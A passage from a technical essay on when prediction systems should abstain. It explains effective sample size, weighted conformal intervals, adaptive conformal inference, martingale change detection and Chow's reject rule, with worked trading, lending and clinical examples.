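When weights are based on distance, the effective size on such a day depends on how fast the weights fall as distance grows. Suppose the two nearest past days are 7 and 8 units away. The Gaussian rule $e^{-d^2/2}$ gives the nearer day about 1,800 times the weight of the other, so the effective size is close to 1, which warns the designer. The rule $1/d$ gives it only 1.14 times the weight. As today gets farther from the past days, the weights under this rule become more equal and the effective size approaches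 the size of the whole archive. The small constant in Vercellino's method has the same effect once it dominates.

A related problem is that the formula counts duplicates as separate cases. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that many simulation methods copy cases in proportion to their weights and then make the weights equal. The formula then returns the full number of cases even if they are all copies of the same one, and total weight wouldn't reveal the duplication either.

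Effective sample size and total weight can also both be high when the inputs look ordinary but no longer predict the same outcome. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, retells Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that a farmer feeds every morning for a hundred days and kills on the next. If that last morning looked like all the others, both figures were 100.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

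The derivation above treats the weights as fixed, but in importance sampling the weights and outcomes both depend on the same cases. Elvira and colleagues list the approximations needed to reach the usual formula anyway. They could find no published article with the last steps of the derivation, only a 2010 blog post by one of them. They also stress that the true effective size depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same weighted cases can be adequate for one quantity and useless for another.

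Two bell curves with the same spread show how large the error can be. If their centres are $D$ standard deviations apart, the formula gives about $ne^{-D^2}$ in large samples. For the average of the shifted feature itself, a more exact calculation gives $ne^{-D^2}/(1+D^2)$. With 1,000 cases and $D=2$, the formula gives 18 and the more exact calculation gives 3.7. At $D=3$, the formula's large-sample value is only 0.12. But when the formula is calculated from actual cases, the result is never less than 1, so a system that reports an effective size of 1 may have much less information than one good precedent would provide.

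The effective sample size can be misleading when very large weights are rare, because the sample may not contain any of them yet. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a method for stabilising such weights and a diagnostic for this problem, $\hat k$, which estimates how slowly the probability of larger and larger weights declines. The paper treats the effective size as unreliable when $\hat k$ exceeds one half, the point beyond which the variance of the weights is infinite.

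As well as the average outcome, a trading system often needs to estimate bad ones, such as the loss on the worst 5 per cent of days. A sample of 521 effective days contains about 26 such days, while a sample of 11 contains about half of one. The evidence for day B might just support a rough guess about the average, but it is almost no use for estimating the worst case.

### Days that share an outcome

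Past outcomes are often not independent. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the outcomes of cases $i$ and $j$, the same derivation gives

$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\rho_{ij}}$$

Suppose the ten crisis days behind day B come from two crashes, each with one day at weight 0.8 and four at 0.2, and outcomes within a crash have a correlation of 0.5. The effective size then falls from 11 to about 5, or to about 3 if all ten days come from one crash. Counting the days in one crash cannot show whether the next crash will resemble it.

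Overlapping periods reduce the count even on ordinary days. If the system forecasts returns over the next 20 trading days, the outcomes for two neighbouring days share 19 of those 20 days. An archive of 1,000 days contains only 50 non-overlapping 20-day periods. Even if daily returns are independent, day A's effective size drops from 521 to between 26 and 48, depending on whether the similar days come in long runs or are scattered through the archive.

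Li proposes a formula for equally weighted market data that includes both effects:

$$n_e=\frac{n}{H+s^2(2\ell-1)+2\pi}$$

Here $H$ is the number of periods that each outcome spans, $\ell$ is how long market regimes last, $s$ measures how much the predictable signal depends on the regime, and $\pi$ allows for predictability in the losses themselves. With 1,000 days, $H=20$, $\ell=60$, $s=0.1$ and $\pi=0$, the effective sample size is 47. Almost all of the reduction comes from the overlap between outcomes, because Li counts the persistence of regimes only to the extent that the signal depends on them.

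Counting only one case per episode can be too pessimistic, though. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) simulated a simplified form of American football in which a model estimates a team's chance of winning from the score, the time and the position of the ball. All 56 plays in a game share one result. A model trained on 4,101 such games was about as accurate as one trained on half as many plays with independent results. Sharing results therefore roughly halved the effective sample size instead of dividing it by 56, presumably because the plays of one game still cover many different situations. Using every play worked much better than keeping one per game. A trading system could likewise keep all ten crisis days, provided it counts them as three or five cases.

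### Judging treatments from hospital records

Doctors face the same problem when they want to know how patients would do under a new treatment policy but can't run a trial. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from the records of patients treated under the old policy. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, explains that each record is usually weighted by the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that the old policy would choose it. If the two policies differ a lot, some of these weights become very large, which makes the estimate unstable.

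The problem grows with the number of decisions, because the ratios for a patient's successive treatments multiply. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, and the doctors agreed with the new policy on 80 per cent of decisions, independently each time. The new policy always prescribes one treatment in a given situation, so a record in which the doctors departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. All the other records have the same weight, so the effective sample size is the number of those records. That is about 1,070 with ten decisions per patient, 115 with 20, and one with 40 (roughly one decision every four hours for a week).

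Analysts can reduce the instability by capping the weights or by replacing some of them with a model of how patients respond. Capping evens out the weights, which raises the effective size, but it also biases the estimate because the weighted records no longer represent the new policy. A higher effective size after capping is therefore not evidence of a better estimate.

The method also assumes that the records contain all the relevant information the doctors used to choose treatments. If doctors gave a stronger drug to patients who looked worse in ways nobody wrote down, the drug will appear less effective than it is. This can happen even with an effective sample size of 10,000.

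### A failure on utility data

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, studied prediction intervals that a system builds from its own past forecast errors. Their method gives more weight to errors from periods in which the data had a similar mix of fast and slow oscillations. An adaptive version also widens the intervals after misses and narrows them after hits.

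On an index of monthly output from US electric and gas utilities, the adaptive version's intervals contained the true value in only 78.4 per cent of 208 months, against a target of 90 per cent. The same method with equal weights reached 88.5 per cent. The adaptive version's median effective sample size was 3.3 (3.7 without the adjustment after misses), although the pool began with 207 past errors. A typical error from a year earlier got less than 0.2 per cent of the maximum weight, so the intervals relied mostly on the last few months.

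Opoku and Banahene attribute the failure to the small effective size, but they have withdrawn a stronger claim. An earlier version of their paper said that four real data series ranked in exactly the same order by effective size as by the method's performance. They now point out that four series is a small number and that the method tied with equal weighting on two of them. Effective size also depends on how many past cases are available and how quickly the weights fall, so an effective size of 50 on one series isn't necessarily better than 40 on another.

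They also withdrew a claim that a safeguard had repaired the failure. The safeguard made the weights fall more slowly if the median effective size was below 20. But it checked the median on the calibration set, where it was 25.7, so it left the weights unchanged. The gap between 25.7 and 3.3 probably arises because a case in the middle of the calibration set has neighbours in time on both sides, while a new case has only earlier ones. An operator should therefore calculate the effective size for each new case at the time of the decision.

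After seeing the failure, the two added a version that did this. With it, 88.9 per cent of months fell inside the intervals, which were 5.1 per cent wider than those from equal weighting. They don't count this result as evidence that the new version would work elsewhere, because they designed it to fix a problem they already knew about. Across nine series, it did not clearly improve interval coverage over equal weighting.

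### Choosing a floor

The floor of 20 in that study is a rule of thumb. At least one method for estimating value at risk, a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed, also sets a minimum effective size. Theory is little help in choosing the number. Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in interval coverage, with one term for mismatch and one for sampling error. At 95 per cent confidence, the sampling term is about $6.2/\sqrt{n_e}$. Reducing it to five percentage points would take an effective size of about 15,500, and below 39 the bound is useless because it exceeds 100 per cent. Opoku and Banahene also found their own bound too loose for a stopping rule. In a simulation with average effective sizes between 137 and 178, its sampling term alone was 18 to 20 percentage points, while the largest average shortfall was 7.

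A more practical approach starts from the precision the decision requires. If returns have a standard deviation of 3 per cent and the trader can tolerate a standard error of 0.5 per cent, the floor for the effective sample size is $(3/0.5)^2=36$. Halving the tolerated error raises the floor to 144. Day B has an effective sample size of 11, which is below both floors.

Total weight should also have a minimum. Weighted conformal intervals with a finite-sample correction suggest one, because a 90 per cent interval becomes infinitely wide when the total weight, measured in identical days, is below 9. For a 99 per cent interval, the limit is 99. Day A meets both minimums. Days B and C meet neither, because their total weights are 4.2 and 0.10, even though day C has an effective sample size of 1,000.

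### Widening the pool or abstaining

When the effective size is too low, the system can abstain or widen the pool by letting the weights fall more slowly with distance. It will always find more cases if it widens the pool far enough. Suppose the weights for day B come from a Gaussian rule, whose *bandwidth* sets how quickly they fall. The table uses the same average returns as before, −1 per cent after crisis days and +0.05 per cent after ordinary ones.

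| Bandwidth | Effective sample size | Total weight | Weight on ordinary days | Forecast return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 4.2 | 24% | −0.75% |
| 7.5% wider | 20 | 6.1 | 41% | −0.57% |
| Doubled | 916 | 183 | 96% | +0.01% |

A slightly wider bandwidth is enough to reach a floor of 20, but it noticeably shifts the forecast towards the one for an ordinary day. Doubling the bandwidth gives day B an excellent effective sample size, but the system then treats it as an ordinary day. The safeguard in the utilities study goes further by giving every past case equal weight if no bandwidth on its list reaches the floor. It therefore treats the whole archive as relevant when relevant evidence is scarcest.

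Widening the pool of past cases is easier to defend when the added cases differ from the current one in ways that hardly affect the outcome. A lender with few precedents for dentists in one town might reasonably include dentists in the next town. Adding calm days to a crisis forecast is much harder to justify.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues offer a method that abstains instead. As it matches past cases to a batch of new ones, it gives each new case a score between 0 and 1. Cases that the past data support poorly tend to get scores near zero. The method drops cases that score below a threshold and repeats the matching for the rest. However, the designer must set a minimum average score in advance, which in effect sets a minimum answer rate. With a minimum of 0.8, the method has to keep most of the batch even if none of the new cases has a precedent. It also needs a batch, while the trading system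 gets only one new day each evening.

A designer can combine the two responses by setting a maximum bandwidth in advance, widening only up to that limit, and abstaining if the effective size is still too low. The designer should calculate the total weight at the original bandwidth. In the table, doubling the bandwidth raised the total weight from 4.2 to 183, so a check made after widening would have passed day B on both measures.

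## Wide prediction intervals and surprising errors

Besides using distances and weights to compare today's inputs with past ones, the system can use its record of forecast errors. Before the outcome is known, it can use past errors to estimate how wide the interval around today's forecast needs to be. Afterwards, a run of unusually large errors is evidence that something has changed, even if the inputs looked ordinary.

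### Building an interval from past errors

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns the forecasts of any model into intervals with guaranteed coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) starts with the simplest version. The designer fits the model on one part of the archive and keeps the rest as a calibration set. The system forecasts each calibration case and records the size of the error. It sorts these $n$ errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. The interval is today's forecast plus or minus that error.

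Suppose the trading system has 99 calibration days and $\alpha$ is 10 per cent. It then uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.6 percentage points and today's forecast is a rise of 0.2 per cent, the interval runs from −1.4 to +1.8 per cent.

The guarantee assumes only that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Today's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in a ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, though a poor model gets wide intervals. With only eight calibration days, the formula requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite 90 per cent interval therefore needs at least nine calibration cases, and a finite 99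 per cent interval needs at least 99.

The 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that about half of these sets give intervals with coverage below 90 per cent. The shortfall can be large when there are few cases. With 11 equally weighted calibration cases, the rule picks the largest of the 11 errors, and about one calibration set in twelve gives a true coverage below 80 per cent. A designer who wants to be 95 per cent sure of reaching 90 per cent can set a higher target. By the standard bound that Pournaderi cites, that target is about 94 per cent with 1,000 calibration cases. With fewer than 150, it would have to be more than 100 per cent.

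It also averages over different kinds of day. In this simple version every interval has the same width, so days A, B and C all get plus or minus 1.6 points. If crisis days make up 1 per cent of the archive, the intervals could miss the outcome on every crisis day and still contain it on 90 per cent of all days.

### Weighting the errors

Under covariate shift, exchangeability fails because some kinds of case are more common now than they were in the archive. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair the method by weighting the errors. The weight $w_i$ of a past case is the probability density of its inputs under present conditions divided by their density in the past. The weight of the new case, $w_{\text{new}}$, follows the same rule. The system converts the weights into shares:

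$$p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j+w_{\text{new}}},\qquad p_{\text{new}}=\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j+w_{\text{new}}}$$

The method then adds up the shares of the past errors, starting with the smallest error, until the sum reaches $1-\alpha$. The error at which this happens sets the width of the interval. The new case also has a share, but its error is still unknown, so the method assigns that share to the worst case, an infinite error.

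Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five features such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 repetitions, they fitted a linear regression to a random quarter of the data, used another quarter as the calibration set and kept the remaining half for testing. They then resampled the test cases so that low frequencies and high values of one thickness measurement came up more often. Because they had chosen the resampling rule, they knew the true weights.

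Ordinary 90 per cent intervals contained the true value in 90.2 per cent of the original test cases but only 82.2 per cent of the resampled ones. Using the true weights raised coverage of the resampled cases to 90.8 per cent. A real system would have to estimate the weights, and using estimates from either of two classifiers raised coverage to 91.0 per cent.

Weighting also made the results vary more from one repetition to the next. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data, reducing the number of calibration cases to the effective sample size of the weighted set. The results varied by almost the same amount, so the smaller effective sample accounted for the extra variation.

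The experiment's conditions favoured the classifiers. Every resampled case came from the original data, so none lay outside the support, and resampling can't change the link from inputs to outcomes. The classifiers could also learn from a whole batch of new cases. The experiment resembles a year with more days like B than usual and none like C.

### When the interval becomes infinite

If the new case's own share is larger than $\alpha$, the shares of all the past errors add up to less than $1-\alpha$. This total falls short of the target even though it includes every past error, so the interval is infinite.

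Today's own weight is the weight that an identical past day would get, which is 1 on days A and B and 99 on day C. The total weights of the past days then lead to these shares:

| Day | Total weight of past days | Today's own weight | Today's own share | Highest level with a finite interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 460 | 1 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| B | 4.19 | 1 | 19% | 81% |
| C | 10.1 | 99 | 91% | 9% |

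Day A has a finite 90 per cent interval, but days B and C do not, because their figures of 19 and 91 per cent exceed the permitted 10. This limit is equivalent to requiring a minimum total weight of nine identical days.

The system can only just produce an 80 per cent interval for day B. It can leave out errors with a combined weight of at most 0.04, and each of the ten crisis days has a weight of at least 0.2, so the interval has to be as wide as the worst error on any of those days.

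*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2024) extends the weighting from intervals to whole probability distributions, where the own share becomes the margin on an estimated probability. On day B, the system's estimate of the chance that the index falls by more than 3 per cent would have a margin of 19 percentage points, because today's own share could belong on either side of that line. On day C the margin would be 91 points. Jonkers and colleagues conjecture that the method is calibrated, and simulations support this, but they leave the proof for later.

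An infinite interval is a good reason to abstain, because it means the past errors can't support the requested level. Such intervals can be common. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) reports a simulation with a strong shift and 500 calibration cases in which 38 per cent of new cases had infinite intervals.

An infinite prediction interval always contains the outcome, so it counts as a success when coverage is measured. If 38 per cent of intervals are infinite and overall coverage is exactly 90 per cent, the finite intervals contain the outcome only 84 per cent of the time. A system that abstains when the interval is infinite and acts otherwise therefore can't assume a 10 per cent error rate on the cases it answers.

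The signal can also disappear when it shouldn't. On day C the true density ratio is infinite, because the archive has nothing like today, and the proof of the guarantee doesn't apply. The own share of 91 per cent depends on where the designer clipped the classifier's probabilities. Clipping at 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.01 and 0.99 would give the past days a total weight of 111 and today a weight of 9, so the own share would be 7.5 per cent and day C would get a finite 90 per cent interval. A longer archive has the same effect. With the original clipping, about 88,000 irrelevant past cases would bring the own share below 10 per cent, and a system that records prices every five minutes collects that many in less than five years.

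Some infinite intervals are avoidable, though. Suppose the outcome depends only on a day's price range, but only volume has changed. Weights based on both features leave few comparable days, even though the change in volume does not affect the outcome. Pournaderi therefore computes the weights from a smaller set of features, or from a combination of them. In the simulation, this cut the proportion of infinite intervals from 37.8 to 8.0 per cent, with average coverage of 92.3 per cent.

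Dropping a feature that matters can make prediction intervals too narrow. Suppose buyers were scarce on half of all past days, forecast errors were large on those days, and buyers are now scarce every day. Without the feature that records this scarcity, today's inputs look the same as before, so every past day gets equal weight. The intervals are then too narrow, and no weighting based on the remaining features can correct them. By removing the feature, the designer has turned covariate shift into concept shift.

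### Why an interval can stay narrow in new territory

Many systems get their intervals from something other than weighted errors, and those intervals needn't widen at all when conditions are new.

A common way to measure uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, several models that differ in their random starting points or in the sample of days they learned from, and see how much their forecasts disagree. But models that learned from the same archive can share its limits. A decision tree, for instance, divides past days into groups and forecasts the average outcome of the group that today falls into. If volume in the archive never exceeded five times its normal level, every tree puts a day with ten times normal volume into the same group as a day with five times. The trees' disagreement is therefore the same at ten, twenty or a hundred times normal volume as at five.

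Another approach is to assume a formula for the distribution of returns and read extreme values off its tail. As with alarm thresholds, the choice between a bell curve and a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom matters most where there is the least data to check it. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, one day in 100 should bring a loss of at least 2.3 per cent under the bell curve and 2.6 per cent under the Student t. For one day in 1,000, the losses are 3.1 and 5.9 per cent.

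A model that assumes heavy tails can still underestimate the risk of extreme losses. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, tested forecasts of value at risk for the US share market on 1,751 trading days from January 2018 to December 2024. One of the models was GARCH-t, which updates its estimate of volatility after every return and assumes heavy (Student t) tails. Losses should have exceeded its 99 per cent bound on about 18 days but did so on 34. After one method of correcting the bound, losses still exceeded it on 2.85 per cent of the calmest fifth of days, compared with 0.29 per cent of the most volatile fifth. This is probably because such a model widens its bound after a large move, so the bound is tightest when a shock hits a calm market.

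Even weighted intervals stay narrow under concept shift, because their guarantee holds only if the link between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. If that link reverses on days like A, today's share of the weight is still 0.2 per cent and the errors on similar past days are as small as before.

### A bound that can't exceed the worst past error

Schmitt proposes a method that combines several of the ideas above, and its details show how a designer can replace a stop with a number. The method takes any model's forecast of value at risk and adds a buffer, which it computes from the model's past errors. An error here is the actual loss minus the forecast bound, so a large positive error means that the model underestimated the risk. Past day $i$ gets the weight

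$$w_i=e^{-\lambda(t-i)}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_t\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The first factor favours recent days, and $\lambda$ sets how fast older ones fade. The second favours days in similar market conditions. Here $z$ consists of volatility over the previous 21 days and the average size of daily moves over the previous five, and $h$ is the bandwidth. With $W$ as the total weight, the buffer is the weighted quantile of past errors at the level

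$$\rho=\min\left\{1,\;(1-\alpha)\left(1+\frac1W\right)\right\}$$

The factor $1+1/W$ accounts for the new case's own share of the weight. For a 99 per cent bound, the expression on the right exceeds 1 whenever $W$ is below 99. Weighted conformal prediction would then return an infinite bound, but Schmitt's formula caps the level at 1 and returns the largest error in the window. On day B, the total weight is 4.2 and the uncapped level would be 123 per cent, so the capped method would base its bound on the largest error in the window. If day C is worse than anything in the archive, that bound may be far too low, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from the bound for day A.

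The method also has a minimum effective sample size. Below that minimum, the system widens the pool instead of stopping: it drops the similarity factor and weights past days by recency alone. If today resembles none of the past days, the buffer then comes mostly from the last few months, whatever conditions were like then.

The minimum effective size doesn't protect against the cap, because the total weight can be too low even when the effective size is large enough. With the decay rate of 1 per cent a day that Schmitt tried, the total weight can't rise above 99.5, even if every past day is a perfect match, yet the effective size is about 200. Almost any difference in market conditions then lowers the total weight below 99, and the bound becomes the worst error in the window. This is consistent with the reported result, in which faster decay made the average bound much wider and cut the proportion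 of days with losses beyond it to 0.29 per cent.

The main comparison used *historical simulation* as the underlying model, which takes its bound directly from the returns of the last 500 days and so adapts slowly. On the most volatile fifth of days, losses exceeded the 99 per cent bound 2.29 per cent of the time when adaptive conformal inference (a method that reacts to recent misses) corrected the model, and 0.86 per cent of the time with Schmitt's weights. According to Schmitt, methods that react to misses widen the bound only after a run of misses, while the weights respond as soon as measured volatility changes.

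A fifth of the test period is about 350 days, so these percentages amount to eight days and three days, against a target of three or four. The weighted bound was also wider, averaging 5.2 per cent of the portfolio against 4.6, and a bank would have to hold more capital to cover it. Recency weights without the similarity factor gave 1.14 per cent, or four days. The same pattern appeared in sixteen other portfolios, with average rates of 1.64 and 0.82 per cent, but these were all US share portfolios over the same seven years and probably shared many of their bad days. With GARCH-t as the underlying model, both methods were already below the target on volatile days, so there was no excess for the similarity weights to correct.

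With Schmitt's settings, the effective size was at least 87 on nine days out of ten, so the system seldom used its minimum. The results are evidence about weighting when there are precedents, but they provide little evidence about the cap or the widened pool on a day without any.

### Adjusting to errors as they arrive

The method in that comparison comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It makes no attempt to judge how similar the past is. After each outcome, it changes the permitted error rate that it uses for the next interval:

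$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate in use on day $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. The step size $\gamma$ was 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 10 per cent, each miss lowers the rate in use by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.05 points.

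If the rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite. Starting from 10 per cent, this takes 23 misses in a row, or about 50 days if every second forecast misses. Until then, the interval can't be wider than the largest error on record, so this method also has a temporary cap.

A larger step size reacts faster but makes the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that a smaller one adapts slowly. A follow-up method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) avoids choosing a single step size. When Schmitt ran it with eight candidate step sizes, losses still exceeded its 99 per cent bound on 1.5 to 1.9 per cent of days, depending on the underlying model.

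Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run share of misses approaches the target for any data, even under concept shift. With their settings, the share of misses after $T$ days lies within $181/T$ of the target, so the proof guarantees a gap of at most five percentage points only after 3,620 trading days, or more than 14 years. A long-run average is also a weak requirement. Pournaderi observes that a rule could meet a 10 per cent target exactly by giving an empty interval 10 per cent of the time, at random, and an infinite one otherwise.

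Gibbs and Candès's main example is the volatility of share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008, intervals with a fixed error rate failed badly, while the adaptive intervals kept their coverage near 90 per cent. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so a month of complete failure, or twenty misses in a row, would lower the average by only four percentage points.

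The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a variant that adjusts the interval's width directly. The interval can grow wider than the largest error on record, but only gradually. Suppose each miss widens the interval by 0.09 percentage points on either side. If typical errors jump from 1.5 to 5 per cent, the interval takes 39 misses to catch up.

### Deciding that the errors have changed

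Adaptive intervals keep the system running with wider margins. A stopping rule also needs a test of whether recent errors come from chance or from a real change in conditions.

The *cumulative-sum chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control, adds up evidence that is too weak to act on from a single day. In the earlier case, the index used to rise after 60 per cent of ordinary days with growing volume, and now rises after 40 per cent. The system keeps a count that goes up by one after each wrong forecast and down by one after each right one, but never below zero. It raises an alarm when the count reaches 12. While the old link holds, a false alarm occurs about once in 1,870 forecasts. After the link reverses, the alarm comes after about 50 forecasts on average.

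If the system holds an index that moves by 1 per cent each day and falls on six days out of ten, it loses about 10 per cent of its position over those 50 forecasts before the alarm. Setting the alarm at 6 instead of 12 shortens the average delay to about 21 forecasts, but false alarms then occur about once every 126 forecasts.

*Test martingales* do a similar job with a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing how errors are distributed. Each day the system computes a *p-value*, the share of all errors so far (including today's) that are at least as large as today's. If the days are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A simple version from the textbook starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $2(1-p)$ each day, so the score nearly doubles after one of the largest errors so far and shrinks after a small one. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever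 reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the system runs.

Detection takes at least seven days, because seven doublings from 1 give 128. If the new errors are less extreme but always fall in the larger half of the ranking, detection takes about 12 days.

That is the delay if the change comes on the first day. During normal operation the score shrinks, and after 100 ordinary days it is typically around $5\times10^{-14}$. It would then need at least 51 doublings to reach 100. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) confirms that such tests can have long delays. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this extra delay, but it also removes the lifetime guarantee, so false alarms will eventually occur.

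Detection is also delayed because each new error joins the ranking. After 100 ordinary days and 100 bad ones, another bad day no longer stands out, because half of the record looks like it. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) measured a median delay roughly nine times as long for one monitor when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary observations. The monitor should therefore compare new errors with a fixed set from before deployment, or at least detect the shift before bad days fill the record. With a fixed set, however, the p-values are no longer independent, and the simple guarantee above no longer holds.

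An alarm based on errors doesn't by itself show what went wrong. The errors may have grown because days like C have become common, or because the link has changed on days like A. *WATCH* (2025) separates these two causes by weighting the p-values to allow for covariate shift and running another martingale on the inputs alone. If the errors trigger an alarm and the inputs don't, concept shift is the likelier cause. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package designed to leave the response to an alarm, such as retraining the model, to the user.

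All these tests can detect concept shift, but only after outcomes are known. If the trading system forecasts 20 days ahead, consecutive outcomes also overlap, so 20 wrong forecasts in a row may amount to one mistake. A lender may wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default. It never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, so the more it abstains, the fewer errors it can monitor.

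## Rules for deciding when to abstain

Distances, evidence counts and past errors can all show that a forecast is weak. Whether the system should then abstain also depends on the losses from errors and from abstaining, since declining a case usually causes some loss. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and refusals for a classifier with exact error probabilities. Such a classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from abstaining.

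### Chow's rule for a loan

Let $p$ be the probability that a decision is wrong. The rule is to abstain if

$$p\times\text{cost of an error}>\text{cost of abstaining}$$

Suppose a lender loses 10,000 when a borrower defaults and pays 200 for a manual review. The expected loss from approving a loan equals the cost of a review when the probability of default is $p=200/10{,}000$, or 2 per cent. If an applicant has a 1 per cent chance of default, the expected loss is 100, so the system approves the loan. At 5 per cent the expected loss is 500, so the system sends the application to a reviewer.

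The system could also reject applicants automatically. If turning away a good borrower costs 800 in lost profit, rejecting an applicant whose chance of default is $p$ has an expected cost of $800(1-p)$. This is below 200 only when $p$ is above 75 per cent, so everyone between 2 and 75 per cent gets a review.

Both thresholds are correct only if reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers miss half of the defaults, a review costs $200+5{,}000p$, and the threshold for review rises from 2 to 4 per cent. In a crisis, the reviewers may have no more relevant experience than the model, and a long queue makes each review more expensive.

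The larger difficulty is that $p$ is an estimate. Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues point out in *SafePredict* that Chow assumed a known probability distribution, which designers rarely have, and that estimating one can be harder than the classification task itself. Suppose the lender's model learned from years when hotels were full, and just after a pandemic has closed the hotels, it estimates a hotel worker's chance of default at 1 per cent. If the true chance is 15 per cent, the lender approves a loan with an expected loss of 1,500 because the calculated loss is only 100. On 1,000 such loans, the lender can expect to lose 1.5 million, when reviewing them all would have cost 200,000.

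In principle, the lender could allow for this. If $q$ is the chance that the model no longer applies, the overall probability of default is $0.01(1-q)+0.15q$, which exceeds 2 per cent when $q$ is above about 7 per cent, so even modest doubt about the model justifies a review. But past loans provide no estimate of $q$ or of the 15 per cent, so somebody has to judge both.

When there are a few precedents, the data can provide a cautious estimate. If none of four similar borrowers defaulted, the estimated probability of default is zero, but the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is 53 per cent. Applying Chow's rule to the upper end would send this applicant to a reviewer. It would take 149 similar borrowers without a default to bring the upper end below 2 per cent. This calculation works for thin evidence like day B's, but not for day C, which has no similar cases to count, or for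 a change in the link, which makes the old cases misleading.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence falls when the model has less information. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, using up to 18 frames from each. When it answered almost every question, it was wrong 23.6 per cent of the time. Having it abstain below a confidence threshold cut the error rate to 9.4 per cent, but it then answered only 63.7 per cent of the questions. Ortiz then reduced each video to six frames, but the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9.

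The results are more mixed than Ortiz's conclusion that the model's confidence doesn't show when it is unable to answer correctly. With six frames, the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9 per cent, and enough confidence figures had dropped below it to lower the answer rate to 53.7 per cent. The threshold therefore still worked after this change, which was mild because the questions and videos were the same.

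### Selective risk and answer rate

Many designers set a target error rate instead of putting a price on each error. The system computes a risk score $r(x)$ for each case and answers if the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. Two figures then describe its performance:

$$\text{selective risk}=\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid r(x)\le\tau],\qquad\text{answer rate}=\Pr[r(x)\le\tau]$$

Neither means much alone, since a system can get a low selective risk by answering only a handful of easy cases.

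A target for selective risk is also weaker than Chow's rule, because it applies to an average. Suppose the lender approves 900 applicants with a 1 per cent chance of default and 100 with an 11 per cent chance. The selective risk is 2 per cent, which meets the target. Chow's rule would send the 100 riskier applicants to a reviewer, because each has an expected loss of 1,100.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the modern theory to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, who in 2010 analysed the trade-off between the two figures and found conditions under which a system can guarantee a low selective risk. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they reached an error rate of 2 per cent while answering 60 per cent of cases. (An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's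 five best guesses.)

Doku proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers selective accuracy if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Suppose approvals with a confidence of 90 to 95 per cent are right 99 per cent of the time, and those above 95 per cent are right only 97 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold from 90 to 95 per cent then discards the more accurate decisions. The condition is close to a restatement of the conclusion, but a designer can check it on held-out data before deployment.

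Doku did this for film recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage. When uncertainty came from missing data, such as when a user had rated few films, the number of past observations worked well as a confidence signal. When uncertainty came from changes over time, raising the threshold on that number broke the condition three times, as often as abstaining at random did. Using recent behaviour or the disagreement between several models instead reduced the violations to one or two. These counts are tiny and come from one split of one dataset, but they fit the point that effective sample size is no protection once the link from inputs to outcomes has changed.

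### Certified thresholds and what they assume

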